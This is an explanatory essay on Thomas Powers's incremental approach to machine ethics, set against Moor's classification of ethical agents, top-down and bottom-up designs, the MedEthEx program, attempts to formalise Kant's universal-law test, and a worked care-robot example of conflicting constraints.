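# Thomas Powers's Incremental Machine Ethics

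## Machine ethics before 2011

Thomas M. Powers, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, proposed in *Incremental Machine Ethics* (2011) that engineers build ethical behaviour into computers step by step, without having to complete a moral theory first. As a machine gains abilities that let it cause, prevent or notice harm or benefit, programmers adapt its constraints, the programmed rules for what it may or must do.

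Powers's proposal belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to make machines themselves behave ethically. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who edited the collection *Machine Ethics*, contrast the field with ethics for the people who use machines. Machine ethics covers what a robot should do when a patient refuses a pill from it, but not whether a hospital may sell its patients' records, which is a question for the people who run the hospital.

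The field grew out of a practical worry about machines that act without supervision. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes how Colin Allen drove from Texas to California and, near the Pacific coast, could not buy fuel with his credit card because the card company's computer had flagged a purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home as suspicious. An employee removed the flag after a telephone call, and little harm was done, but an automated medical system could refuse someone an operation in much the same way. Hundreds of engineers may work on separate modules of such a system, and often none of them can predict how the whole will act in a new situation. Ordinary product safety deals with hazards such as a toaster catching fire, but on this view a machine that chooses among options also needs some way to consider the harm in each.

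Writers in machine ethics use the term "artificial moral agent" for a machine whose own decisions people can judge morally. They disagree about what that requires. Allen and colleagues put off the question of whether a machine could be genuinely ethical or free, and asked only how to get it to act as if it were a moral agent.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, first published a classification of the more and less demanding senses of "ethical machine" in 2006. He restated it in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor 2007), where he says there are at least four kinds of ethical agent.

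An *ethical-impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A computerised watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually of safety or security, built into its design. Moor's example is a cash machine, which pays out the right amount, checks that the funds are there and often limits daily withdrawals. It reacts in fixed ways to fixed situations and has no representation of why they matter.

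An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, decide what to do, and resolve conflicts between principles. Moor had to take his example from fiction. The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories consult three laws before they act. They must not harm humans or let them come to harm, they must obey humans, and they must protect themselves, with earlier laws taking precedence. A *full ethical agent* makes such judgments and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something). The standard example is a normal adult human.

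Moor wanted researchers to aim at explicit agents. He thought full agency was too high a target and might never be reachable, while aiming only for implicit agency was "to be content with too little". He did not think a machine's lack of consciousness ruled out explicit agency. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), he observes that a chess program has no consciousness but plays well because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. The Andersons also favored explicit agents because a machine that represents its principles can cite one to justify what it did, which a machine that merely behaves correctly cannot do.

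In the 2007 article, Moor also allowed that the difference between an implicit and an explicit agent may sometimes be only a matter of degree. If so, when a designer keeps adding ethical considerations to something like a cash machine, there need not be a single point at which ethics enters.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

*Artificial Morality* (2005), by Allen, Smit and Wallach, distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches to giving an explicit agent its ethics. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen used the same division in *Moral Machines* (2009), their book on the field for general readers.

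In a top-down approach the engineer chooses an ethical theory or a set of principles, and the machine works out what follows from it in a given situation. Act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best net consequences for everyone affected, looks made for this treatment. The Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen wrote its pleasure-based version as an algorithm. For each possible action the machine computes

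total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability),

summing over the people affected, with intensity on a scale from −2 to 2 and duration in, say, days. Suppose one action would give two people a mild pleasure (intensity 1) for three days with probability 0.5. It scores 2 × (1 × 3 × 0.5) = 3. Another action would certainly give one person a strong pleasure (intensity 2) for two days. It scores 4, so the machine picks it.

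The arithmetic is easy, but getting the numbers for it is most of the problem. Wallach wrote in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) that the computer would need extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the effects of actions. There is also no natural point at which to stop counting those effects, which is why Allen and colleagues suspected that some key ethical principles cannot be effectively computed.

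Rules spare a machine from endlessly adding up consequences, but they can conflict with one another. Asimov based much of his fiction on such conflicts, as when two people give a robot contradictory orders. Even a single rule can have unwanted results. Moor points out that a robot forbidden to let humans come to harm might have to roam the world preventing accidents, or obstruct its owner's plans because they carry some risk. Formal logic offers only partial help. In 2006, Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed encoding obligations and permissions in a logic so that a computer could prove that a robot takes only permissible actions. That would be a strong guarantee, but they did not commit to a view of which actions are permissible, leaving others to supply the ethics. Powers's own attempt to program Kant's ethics is also a top-down project.

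Wallach and Allen concluded in *Moral Machines* that top-down theorising was "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought they reached this conclusion too quickly, and cited a 2007 program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya for trolley problems, the thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Pereira and Saptawijaya started from judgments shared by people in very different populations and found them consistent with the principle of double effect (roughly, that one may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect but not as a means). They then wrote that principle as a logic program whose reasons humans can follow. The program is a fair counterexample to the claim that no principle can run on a computer, but it is weaker evidence about machines in general, because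 a trolley problem states who will die under each option and so the program doesn't have to predict the outcomes.

In a bottom-up approach, the engineer supplies examples, rewards or a simulated environment, and the machine learns how to behave. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, trained a simple neural network on cases of killing and allowing to die that he had classed as acceptable or unacceptable, such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved". The network then gave plausible answers to many new cases. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki suggested using far more examples, by having household robots search the web for opinions about behaviour and follow the majority. Others, including Peter Danielson, simulated evolution to see whether cooperation would emerge among artificial agents.

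Learned behaviour is hard to check. Guarini's network produced verdicts without reasons, so a designer could test it on further cases but could not tell from inspecting it what it would do in the next one. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, calls the results mixed and thinks such a network would probably also need top-down principles, for both accuracy and explanation. Guarini himself argued that principles are needed for revision, because building an agent that cannot question the cases it learned from assumes that its designer made no mistakes. Evolutionary methods had the further problem that nobody could say what goal an evolving moral agent should have. Allen and colleagues thought that raising a machine like a child might be the most practicable route, but noted that the process is unreliable with children.

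In hybrid approaches, the engineer programs some ethical principles and the machine learns the rest, such as how to apply the principles or weigh them against each other. *Moral Machines* offers the virtues as a model in its chapter *Merging Top‐Down and Bottom‐Up* (2009). A designer can describe honesty explicitly, while a person, on Aristotle's account, acquires it through experience. Combining the methods lets each make up for the other's weaknesses. Wallach saw integration as the difficulty, since different kinds of software, each with its own way of representing the world, have to work as one system. Hybrids also don't remove conflicts of value. In an interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen said that duties, consequences and dispositions are all relevant to a moral decision, with none of them paramount, and that engineers were "a long way" from building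 sufficiently sophisticated hybrids.

### The Andersons' medical-ethics program

One hybrid, MedEthEx, did work on a very small problem. The Andersons and Armen built the program to advise health-care workers when a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment. The worker must decide whether to accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind.

The ethics came from an established list of four principles of biomedical ethics. This dilemma involves three of them: respect for the patient's autonomy, nonmaleficence (do not harm the patient) and beneficence (promote the patient's welfare). These are prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. The Andersons think such a theory fits moral life better than a single absolute rule, but it has no procedure for cases in which the duties conflict. In their Philosophy Now article *How Machines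 Can Advance Ethics*, they credit their solution to the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which involves generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the generalisation on further cases, and repeating the process.

The program describes each of the two actions by three numbers, one per duty, from −2 for the worst violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. On this scale the dilemma has only 18 possible cases. The team gave the learning program four of them, each marked with the ethically preferable action, and made four counterexamples by swapping the two actions. The learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It began with the most general hypothesis, that every action is preferable to every other, which fits both the four correct examples and the four reversed ones. It then added and tightened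 conditions until the rule covered all of the correct examples and none of the reversed ones. Each condition sets a minimum for the difference between the two actions' scores on a duty.

In an invented example, a patient refuses an antibiotic out of an irrational fear and will suffer harm without it. Accepting the refusal might score +1 for autonomy, because the decision is not fully the patient's own, −1 for nonmaleficence and −1 for beneficence. Trying again to persuade the patient might score −1, +1 and +1. The scores for trying again minus those for accepting are −2, +2 and +2. If the patient had decided freely and with full understanding, accepting would have scored +2 for autonomy, and the difference for autonomy would have been −3. Under a rule that allows a loss of two points on autonomy but not three, the health-care worker should try again with the frightened patient but accept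 a free and informed refusal.

The principle that MedEthEx learned is to challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. The principle gave the correct answer in the remaining 14 cases. To the Andersons' knowledge, nobody had stated it before, although it was implicit in ethicists' judgments.

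Getting 14 out of 14 cases right from four examples is impressive, but all the cases came from one small grid, with the same duties, scale and two possible actions. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one the team had abstracted from a published discussion by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, assuming that their colleagues would agree. Wallach saw early promise in the program but doubted that it would handle the nuances of more complex cases.

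The Andersons also used the principle in a second system, EthEl, which reminds patients to take their medication and decides when a refusal is serious enough to notify an overseer. Notifying the overseer replaces the "try again" option in MedEthEx. EthEl acts on its own conclusions, whereas MedEthEx only advises, and the Andersons counted EthEl as an explicit ethical agent, at least minimally and in its narrow domain. However, it relies on a doctor to supply the effects of a missed dose. The doctor enters the greatest possible harm and benefit, and the hours until the harm takes effect and the benefit is lost, and EthEl calculates from these figures.

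### No specification for a moral agent

MedEthEx succeeded in cases where ethicists largely agreed and people could give the machine the facts. Around 2010, neither condition held for a moral agent meant to handle a broad range of situations. Allen and colleagues wrote that engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but "there's no clear task specification for moral behavior".

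The gap was partly in ethics and partly in engineering. The Andersons conceded that no implementation could be more complete than the theory ethicists had accepted, and they asked for a consistent framework that could be updated as ethicists settled disputed questions. On the engineering side, Moor considered computers' shortage of common-sense knowledge probably the most serious objection to the whole enterprise, since ethical decisions so often depend on such knowledge. Top-down machines lacked the knowledge to apply their principles. Learning methods could not make up for the shortage because, as Wallach judged in 2009, they fell far short of the learning seen in very young children. These problems also affected hybrids, which needed both approaches to work.

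Some authors responded by proposing more modest goals. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argued that general-purpose human ethics was the wrong model, and that special-purpose machines might manage with special-purpose moralities. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, could bypass disputes between ethical theories by basing his work on military robots on the agreed international rules of war. Allen and colleagues had already described how an engineer might treat ethics as another set of constraints on a program, some hard (never to be violated) and others soft (able to be stretched to pursue other goals). They called the result "bounded morality". Such a machine behaves inoffensively as long as every situation it meets fits the constraints its designers predicted, but a new sensor, arm or network connection can take it into situations they did not predict.

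## Powers's attempt to program Kant's ethics, 2005–2009

Powers was a scholar of Immanuel Kant before he worked on machine ethics. He wrote his 1995 dissertation on "Formalism in Kant's Ethics", and his *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 1997 talk on "Some Problems with Kantian Ethical Formalism". Formalism here is the view that one can tell from the form of a principle whether it is morally acceptable, without a prior list of good and bad acts. Computers are good at checking forms, but Powers had worked on the objections to formalism years before he wrote about programming it.

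Powers made the case for a Kantian program in a symposium paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005). He argued that theories like Kant's look promising because judging by rules already resembles a computation. The program takes a description of a proposed act, applies a test and returns a verdict. He developed the idea in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006).

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, the computer scientist Taylor Olson (2026) describes another attraction of Kant's test for a programmer. Many top-down systems start from rules about particular acts, such as "do not harm". People then have to list their moral intuitions in advance, and a machine with only that rule would condemn a surgeon for cutting into a willing patient. Kant's principle does not refer to particular acts, and it also takes account of a person's purpose in acting.

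### The universal-law test

A maxim is the rule a person acts on, of the form "in these circumstances, for this purpose, I will do this". Kant's supreme principle of morality, the categorical imperative, has several versions. The first, the Formula of Universal Law, allows people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as laws for everyone. The test is whether a person can will a world where everyone acts on the maxim without contradiction. Olson warns against the common misreading that the test is whether the person would like everyone else to behave the same way, as in the Golden Rule.

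A program that applies the test must first state the maxim. In Olson's example, Karli wants to travel but has no money, and considers promising to repay her friend Jan with no intention of doing so. Her maxim is "to get money for travel, I will make a false promise to repay it". If Karli added her own name and today's date to the circumstances, a world in which everyone followed her maxim would hardly differ from the real one, and the maxim would pass the test. Olson leaves circumstances out of his formal maxims because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want.

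Next, the program universalises the maxim by replacing the names with variables. In Olson's notation, slightly simplified, Karli's maxim becomes

∀x (Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)) → ∃y Does(x, FalsePromise(y))).

In words, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone.

The program then tests for a contradiction. In a world where everyone short of money made false promises, Jan would not believe Karli's promise, and Karli would not get the money. She cannot consistently rely on her promise working while also willing a world in which such promises fail.

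Finally, the program sorts the act into the traditional categories of forbidden, permissible or obligatory. An act is forbidden if its maxim fails. To separate the other two, the program can test the maxim of not doing the act. If that maxim fails, the act is obligatory, and if both maxims pass, the act is permissible but optional. Karli's false promise is forbidden, so she is obliged not to make it.

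### Mere consistency

Powers considered three accounts of how the test works. In the simplest, which he called "mere consistency", the machine deduces what to do directly from the facts. It could use a theorem prover, a program that derives logical consequences, to check whether the universalised maxim leads to a contradiction.

For Karli's maxim, none would come. "Everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise" is a perfectly consistent sentence. To get a contradiction, the programmer has to add something like the following premises:

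- If everyone who wants money makes false promises, nobody believes a promise to repay.
- Nobody lends money on a promise they do not believe.
- Karli's promise gets her the money.

The first two statements, together with the universalised maxim, entail that Karli's promise does not get her the money, which contradicts the third. If the programmer leaves out any of the three, the contradiction disappears. The formula therefore rules out the false promise only when combined with some facts about how people lend.

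Powers saw this in 2005 and proposed adding subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules to the test. He warned that without them the test might be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, connects this worry to Hegel's complaint that Kant's formula is an "empty formalism".

Some of Kant's own examples need more than facts about lending. His argument that suicide out of self-love fails the test relies on the additional claim that the purpose of self-love is to further life. McDonald reports that Powers drew on several Kant scholars to show that Kant supplements the formula in this way. Kant also condemned a maxim of ignoring people in need. He granted that a world where everyone followed it could exist, but objected that nobody could rationally will to live in it. A program that checks only whether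 the universalised world is possible would accept this maxim.

That gap affects the sorting step too. According to McDonald, Powers pointed out that the formula, understood as a constraint, identifies only what is forbidden, not what is permissible or obligatory. Also testing the omission seems to solve the problem only if the test catches every bad maxim. If it misses some, a verdict of "forbidden" is still informative, but "permissible" may just mean that the program lacked the premise it needed. This test would classify ignoring people in need as permissible.

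First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", also imposes a limit. If there is a contradiction, a theorem prover can always find it eventually. If there is none, the prover may run forever, and no general method can determine in every case that it should stop. A machine could therefore wait indefinitely for permission to do something harmless. Programmers can avoid this by restricting the language or the number of objects it covers, but they then lose the generality that made Kant's test attractive.

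Philosophers disagree about what sort of contradiction to look for. On the logical interpretation, Karli cannot conceive of her act in the universalised world, because the practice of promising would not exist there. This interpretation handles violence poorly, since murder does not depend on any convention. On the teleological interpretation, the contradiction is a conflict with purposes that all rational agents supposedly have. Olson chose the practical interpretation, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone adopted the maxim. Murdering for money fails this test because someone else would then murder the murderer for the same money.

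### Commonsense reasoning with exceptions

Another difficulty is that the supplementary principles have exceptions. Suicide out of self-love may be wrong, but Kant might have allowed someone to die to save the people they love. McDonald credits Powers with the point that such principles generally hold and that a counterexample does not refute them.

Ordinary deductive logic cannot treat them this way because it is monotonic, which means that adding premises never stops a conclusion from following. In a nonmonotonic logic, a conclusion may no longer follow once a new fact is added. In his second reading, Powers models the categorical imperative on this kind of commonsense reasoning. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* cites the computer scientist Raymond Reiter's default logic of 1980, whose rules have the form "if A is true, and it is consistent to assume B, conclude C".

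A programmer might write this default rule for Karli's case: "if an act is a false promise, and it is consistent to assume that nothing excuses the act, conclude that the act is forbidden". From the facts about Karli and Jan, the machine concludes that she must not make the promise. Suppose the machine then receives the information that Jan is holding a child captive and will release the child only if Karli promises to pay a ransom. If the programmer has listed saving a life as an excuse, the machine withdraws its conclusion.

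This looks much more like human judgment, but the programmer has decided the hard part by writing the list of excuses. It is unclear whether a Kantian may include this one, because Kant sometimes appears to forbid lying even to save an innocent person from a murderer, a conclusion that most people reject. Defaults can also conflict. If one rule forbids Karli to deceive and another requires protecting the child, default logic allows two incompatible sets of conclusions without choosing between them. McDonald reads Powers as arguing that nobody has a clear way to put principles with exceptions into a computable form. Default logic can represent exceptions, but programmers still have to specify them and decide which rule takes priority.

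### Coherence and belief revision

On the third reading, the machine checks whether a maxim fits with everything else it accepts. Powers compared this kind of deliberation to belief revision, the logic of changing a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it. A later paper on Kant's philosophy of law, *Rightful Machines*, suggests that a nonmonotonic logic can meet Kant's demand for consistency only with reservations, and that a logic of belief revision may be preferable.

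The standard theory describes revision in two steps. If K is the present set of beliefs and p is the new information, then

K \* p = (K − ¬p) + p.

The reasoner removes just enough from K so that K no longer implies that p is false, and then adds p. In a moral version, K might contain facts about lending and commitments such as "do not deceive friends", and p would be Karli's maxim stated as a law for everyone.

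This approach is attractive because the machine tests the maxim against its other commitments, and can also detect and repair conflicts between existing ones. But the standard theory always accepts new information, so a machine that followed it strictly would adopt Karli's maxim and drop its commitment to honesty. A moral version has to be able to reject a new maxim.

The machine can usually restore consistency in several ways, so it needs a ranking of its commitments. It could reject the false promise, give up the rule against deceiving friends, or drop the belief that Jan is a friend, and logic alone does not determine which. Theorists of belief revision usually add a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant the reasoner is to give them up, but in the moral case that ranking is itself a moral judgment. The starting commitments also matter. A machine that began with those of a consistent swindler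 could reach a coherent set of maxims in which Karli's is acceptable.

### Tonkens's objection

In 2009, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens objected that people often asked whether engineers could implement an ethical theory in a machine, but never whether they should. He thought the theory itself must permit the creation of machines that follow it, and concluded that building Kantian machines would violate Kant's ethics.

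In *Autonomous Reboot*, White describes the challenge as two demands. A Kantian agent has to be "rational" and "free", while machine ethicists are thought to want agents that are perfectly ethical and not merely reliable. These demands are hard to meet together because, as *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* explains, Kant holds that the moral law is an "ought" for an agent only if the agent could also act immorally. A Kantian machine would therefore have to be capable of doing wrong.

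Another version of Kant's principle, the Formula of Humanity, adds to the problem because it forbids treating a person merely as a means. A free and rational machine would presumably count as a person in Kant's sense, and engineers who built one to do a job would have trouble showing that they respected it as an end in itself.

The objection is strong against anyone who wants to build a full Kantian agent, but Powers had a more modest aim. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, he asks only whether a machine could exhibit "a simulacrum of ethical deliberation", and adds that perhaps "a great many humans do no better". A program can return "forbidden" for Karli's maxim without being free. If it is not free, it is not a person, and its makers do not wrong it by using it. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* also concludes that people cannot morally want robots to be genuine moral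 agents, only to simulate moral behaviour.

Powers wrote about the subject for general readers in *Machines and Moral Reasoning* (2009), which begins with Alan Turing's proposal to treat successful imitation of human conversation as sufficient for intelligence. Simulated deliberation could similarly be judged by performance. But the machine would be Kantian only in its procedure, because Kant cared whether people act from duty, and a program that sorts maxims has no such motive. Tonkens's objection would regain its force if engineers ever had good reason to think that their machines were free in Kant's sense.

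### The trouble with programming one complete theory

None of these obstacles shows that a computer cannot run a Kantian test. Olson gives formal proofs for three cases in his logic, with no moral intuitions built in, provided someone supplies enough background knowledge about the world. But progress was slow. He quotes researchers who in 2018 still called formalising the universal-law test an open problem, and he knows of only one other recent attempt.

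Olson also had to choose one reading of a disputed formula. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that this difficulty affects every moral theory. Even engineers who agree on Kant have to decide what his terms mean. One strict meaning, such as "never utter a statement you believe to be false", will make the machine do things that most people consider wrong, while a flexible meaning may let it find loopholes that justify terrible behaviour.

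Programming Kant's ethics is therefore not one well-defined task, and choosing a complete theory saves less work than it seems to. In Karli's case, the programmer still had to supply the psychology of lending, the list of excuses and the ranking of commitments, and would have to add to them whenever the machine met a new kind of case. If programmers must keep extending the rules anyway, they may not need the complete theory first. This may be part of why Powers turned to the incremental approach of 2011, though that is an inference from the order and content of his work. He continued to work on Kantian machines afterwards, and lists a 2016 talk with the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia on a "deontological non-monotonic machine ethics" and a 2025 chapter titled "Deontology in AI".

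## The 2011 proposal to adapt constraints to a machine's abilities

Powers published *Incremental Machine Ethics* in the March 2011 issue of IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine, a special issue on the ethics of robotics. In the abstract, Powers defines his approach as "a successive adaptation of programmed constraints to new, morally relevant abilities in computers".

Under the incremental approach, programmers add a constraint or change an old one each time a robot gains an ability that matters morally. For example, a camera lets a robot notice that someone is hurt, but also lets it spy on people. A faster processor may not give the robot any new ability of this kind.

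Powers says this approach lets engineers make progress while their knowledge of both ethics and computer systems is limited, and lets them avoid the broader philosophical questions about whether computers are intelligent or autonomous. To stop a robot arm from injuring people, for example, a programmer has to know how fast the arm moves and how hard a blow people can take, but not whether the robot understands what an injury is.

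In *Roboethics*, the issue's guest editors, Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos, describe incrementalism as a practical proposal for engineering robots and giving them "ethical sanction" at the same time. This suggests that people would approve each of a machine's abilities as they build it, rather than only inspecting the finished product. The editors regard robots as tools whose makers bear the moral responsibility, and they call a robot with a conscience and free choice speculative. Both people who share that view and people who expect robots to become moral agents can adopt Powers's approach.

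Tamas Madl and Stan Franklin describe the procedure in more detail in a chapter of Trappl's collection *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* (2015). On their account of Powers, developers begin with a small set of constraints, test the system and add more if necessary. They can later alter or remove a constraint if they find a more precise or effective one. Testing may therefore reveal a missing constraint even when the machine has gained no new ability. Madl and Franklin also recommend restricting a robot to one domain, but as a separate way of simplifying the problem.

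Programmers write the constraints themselves, as in a top-down approach, but they revise them in response to the machine's new abilities rather than deriving each change from a finished theory. The machine does not have to learn its constraints, unlike in a bottom-up approach. Programmers start with specific rules and may never need a general test, whereas in Powers's Kantian project the programmer started with a general test and then had to supply facts, exceptions and priorities before it gave sensible answers.

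The approach has more in common with the "bounded morality" of Allen and colleagues, which can fail when a new sensor or arm takes a machine into situations its designers did not predict. Powers proposes revising the constraints when a machine gains such a part. Peter Asaro's *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006) had also suggested that robots might move gradually along a continuum from amoral to fully autonomous moral agents as they gain ethical capabilities. Powers's proposal differs from Asaro's continuum in being about what engineers should do along the way, rather than what robots might become.

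### A care robot as an illustration

The following care robot is an invented illustration. Its engineers give it three abilities, one after another, and write a constraint for each:

- The robot can move around a flat. It must move slowly and stay at least half a metre away from people.
- It can recognise people. It must not tell anyone outside the flat who is there or what they are doing.
- It can detect falls and call for help. If someone falls and does not get up, it must alert a caregiver.

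Suppose a resident, Maria, falls in the bathroom and stays on the floor. The third constraint requires the robot to message the caregiver, but the message would reveal who is in the flat and what has happened to her, which the second constraint forbids. The first constraint also prevents the robot from coming close enough to check whether she is breathing.

The engineers can adapt the older constraints so that, in an emergency, the robot may send Maria's name and location to the caregiver and report that she fell, but may not send pictures. It may also approach a person lying on the floor. These changes settle Maria's case but leave others open. If she slips, gets up and asks the robot not to tell her daughter, it should probably stay silent, although she may have hit her head. The engineers also have to choose how long the robot waits for her to get up before it sends an alert. This is partly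 a moral choice, because a short wait produces unwanted alerts and a long one leaves an injured person without help.

Designers of real care robots face both demands. Anderson and Anderson discuss a proposed care system that seems to violate a woman's privacy by watching her, and that promises to remind her of her favourite television show. They doubt that it could decide correctly when a more important duty conflicts with that promise. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* accepts care robots only if users' data stay private and the robots' language models run offline. It also calls for robots to predict patients' needs in emergencies, such as when a patient becomes unresponsive. To call for help, even a very private robot needs at least one channel to the outside.

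With one constraint per ability, a machine with k abilities has

k(k − 1)/2

pairs of constraints that might conflict. That is 3 pairs for 3 abilities, 45 for 10 and 1,225 for 50. Each new ability adds as many pairs as there are older constraints, so the fiftieth ability adds 49. Maria's fall involved all three constraints at once, and checking every group of three would mean 120 checks for 10 abilities and 19,600 for 50.

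Most of these checks would be trivial, because many constraints never apply at the same time, but the engineers have to find out which ones do. Abilities can also combine to create a new ability that needs its own constraint. For example, a robot that can move and recognise people can follow a particular person from room to room, which neither ability allows by itself.

### Choosing constraints without a complete theory

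An engineer who adds a privacy constraint when a robot starts to recognise faces already thinks that privacy matters. An engineer concerned only with physical injury would not count face recognition as a morally relevant ability and would add no constraint. The approach therefore seems to need a moral theory from the start to identify the abilities that call for constraints.

The proposal does require moral judgments, but not a full moral theory. Utilitarians and Kantians would both help Maria rather than leave her on the floor, though for different reasons. Engineers can also borrow judgments from institutions that had to make them without waiting for philosophers to agree. Madl and Franklin follow Asaro in treating the law as a practical starting point, and suggest basing tests for robots on legal cases and UNESCO's bioethics case studies.

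Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, propose that people should not let a machine act autonomously in any domain where there is no consensus about how it should behave. They think critics reject the whole field too quickly because these critics imagine that every ethical dilemma is a contentious matter of life and death.

An incremental engineer could apply this limit to one ability at a time. The robot's makers could let it call for help now but leave out the ability to restrain a confused resident who wants to go out at night. The weak point is that people who agree about broad cases often disagree about the details. Nearly everyone wants the robot to report a serious fall, but they may disagree about whether it should wait ten seconds or two minutes, and about whether it should obey Maria when she asks it not to report a minor one.

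Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, surveyed the field nine years after Powers's article and still found no consensus on which ethical theory best suits any particular domain, or on which technique best implements a given theory. Nallur speculates that ethics for specific domains might be a stepping stone, which is similar to Powers's proposal. But the survey also lists the objective validation of ethical machines as an unresolved problem. This directly affects the incremental approach, because developers who test after every step need a standard for deciding whether the machine has passed.

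### Harm before the constraint arrives

If engineers adapt constraints in response to new abilities, a machine may do harm with an ability before they have dealt with it. For example, a car maker that wrote its rule about pedestrians only after the first collision would technically comply with the approach.

Engineers usually add an ability on purpose, however, so they can finish the constraint before they switch the ability on. Madl and Franklin suggest doing this with a method from test-driven development, the practice of writing tests for software before writing the software itself. For each of a robot's functions, developers would simulate situations and define acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. When a robot detects a person falling, for example, an acceptable outcome is that it immediately calls for help, checks for vital signs and injuries, and calls an ambulance if necessary.

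After every change, the developers would run all the old tests again. Suppose they add a rule sending the robot to recharge when its battery is low. If the robot then goes to recharge during the simulated fall instead of calling for help, the failed test shows that the new rule needs a constraint. The tests could also keep running while the robot is in use, and a mechanism would turn it off as soon as it failed one.

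This is a sensible way to make Powers's approach preventive, but Madl and Franklin only propose the tests and report no results. They built only part of their example, a simulated CareBot that fetches food, drinks and medicine in a simple two-dimensional world and alerts caregivers when a patient shows no vital signs.

Tests also cover only the situations that someone thought of, and *Moral competency in autonomous agents* points out that designers cannot imagine every use people will find for a robot. Physical limits help because a weak, slow arm does less damage even in a situation nobody predicted. Madl and Franklin cite a design for a personal robot with restricted force, speed and range of motion.

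Physical limits do little to prevent other harms, such as those caused by a message that reveals a secret. Engineers can prepare a constraint only if they know the ability is coming, and they may not foresee abilities that nobody programmed.

### Conflicts among constraints

Rerunning the tests can reveal that two constraints conflict, but developers still have to decide what the machine should do. Madl and Franklin give the example of a diabetic patient who asks CareBot for a dessert with a dangerous amount of sugar. Respecting the request conflicts with protecting the patient's health. Their simplest solution is to have the robot contact a caregiver or doctor, who might explain the danger or suggest another dessert.

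Referring conflicts to people fits an incremental approach because developers can start with many referrals and reduce them as they learn which answers are right. But this fails when nobody answers the telephone. For that case, Madl and Franklin propose that the robot simulate the consequences of the two options and compare them, though they had not implemented this.

Developers could instead put all the constraints in a strict order of priority. For a machine with 50 constraints, one list would settle all 1,225 pairs and save a lot of work, but it would give bad answers. If alerts always outranked privacy, the caregiver would hear about every harmless fall, and with the order reversed, Maria would stay on the floor. The right response depends on how badly she is hurt, so the developers need exceptions or weights, much as the Andersons needed numbers for the strength of each duty in MedEthEx.

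As the exceptions and weights accumulate, they begin to resemble the moral theory that the approach was supposed to do without. An incrementalist can reply that a theory built this way has at least been tested on real cases and needs to cover only what the machine can do. That reply is fair for a care robot with ten abilities, but it becomes harder to defend as the machine gains more, because every new ability creates new pairs to check and may undermine developers' earlier decisions.

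### Moral agency in Powers's 2013 paper

In *On the Moral Agency of Computers* (2013), Powers asks whether a computer could be a genuine moral agent and concludes that some future computers could. He doesn't expect a sudden advance in programming or hardware to prove him right, and he doubts that engineers will design moral agency as though it were a software module. Citing his 2011 article, he writes that progress in computers' moral abilities is incremental and should come from engineers responding to greater functionality and "(alas) lethality".

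He also warns that arguments from cost and efficiency can persuade people to deploy computers before the machines are as safe and morally discerning as one would expect the best human agents to be. Such arguments also lead people to overestimate what the machines can do.

Powers compares the decision to hiring someone for a completely new position. The applicant's earlier jobs and impressive skills are relevant, but they do not guarantee success. Similarly, a robot's years of delivering meals without an accident provide very little evidence about whether it can tell a harmless fall from an emergency. The comparison adds to the 2011 definition, which refers only to new abilities. A machine can also need new constraints because people have given it a new job, even if its abilities have stayed the same.

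Most of the paper is about what makes something a moral agent. Powers starts from the philosopher Donald Davidson's theory of action, in which people act for reasons. A reason consists of intentional states, which are states that are about something, such as desires and beliefs. If Smith embraces Jones, the reason may be that Smith wants to appear warm and believes that an embrace will achieve this. Powers defines a moral agent as one that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient, a being to whom harm matters morally.

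For Powers, a moral agent needs internal intentional states, which are its own and cause its actions. A warning on a screen is about something only because people gave the symbols their meaning. Even a shovel is about something in this weak sense, since the shape of its handle reflects the designer's idea of a human hand. Powers calls such states external. He imagines a computer that kills Jones because it represents where Jones is standing, that Jones is to be killed, and that it should use lethal force. If these states caused the killing in the normal operation of the software, he thinks people would be tempted to call the computer a moral agent. They would not be tempted if an electrical surge had set off the weapon.

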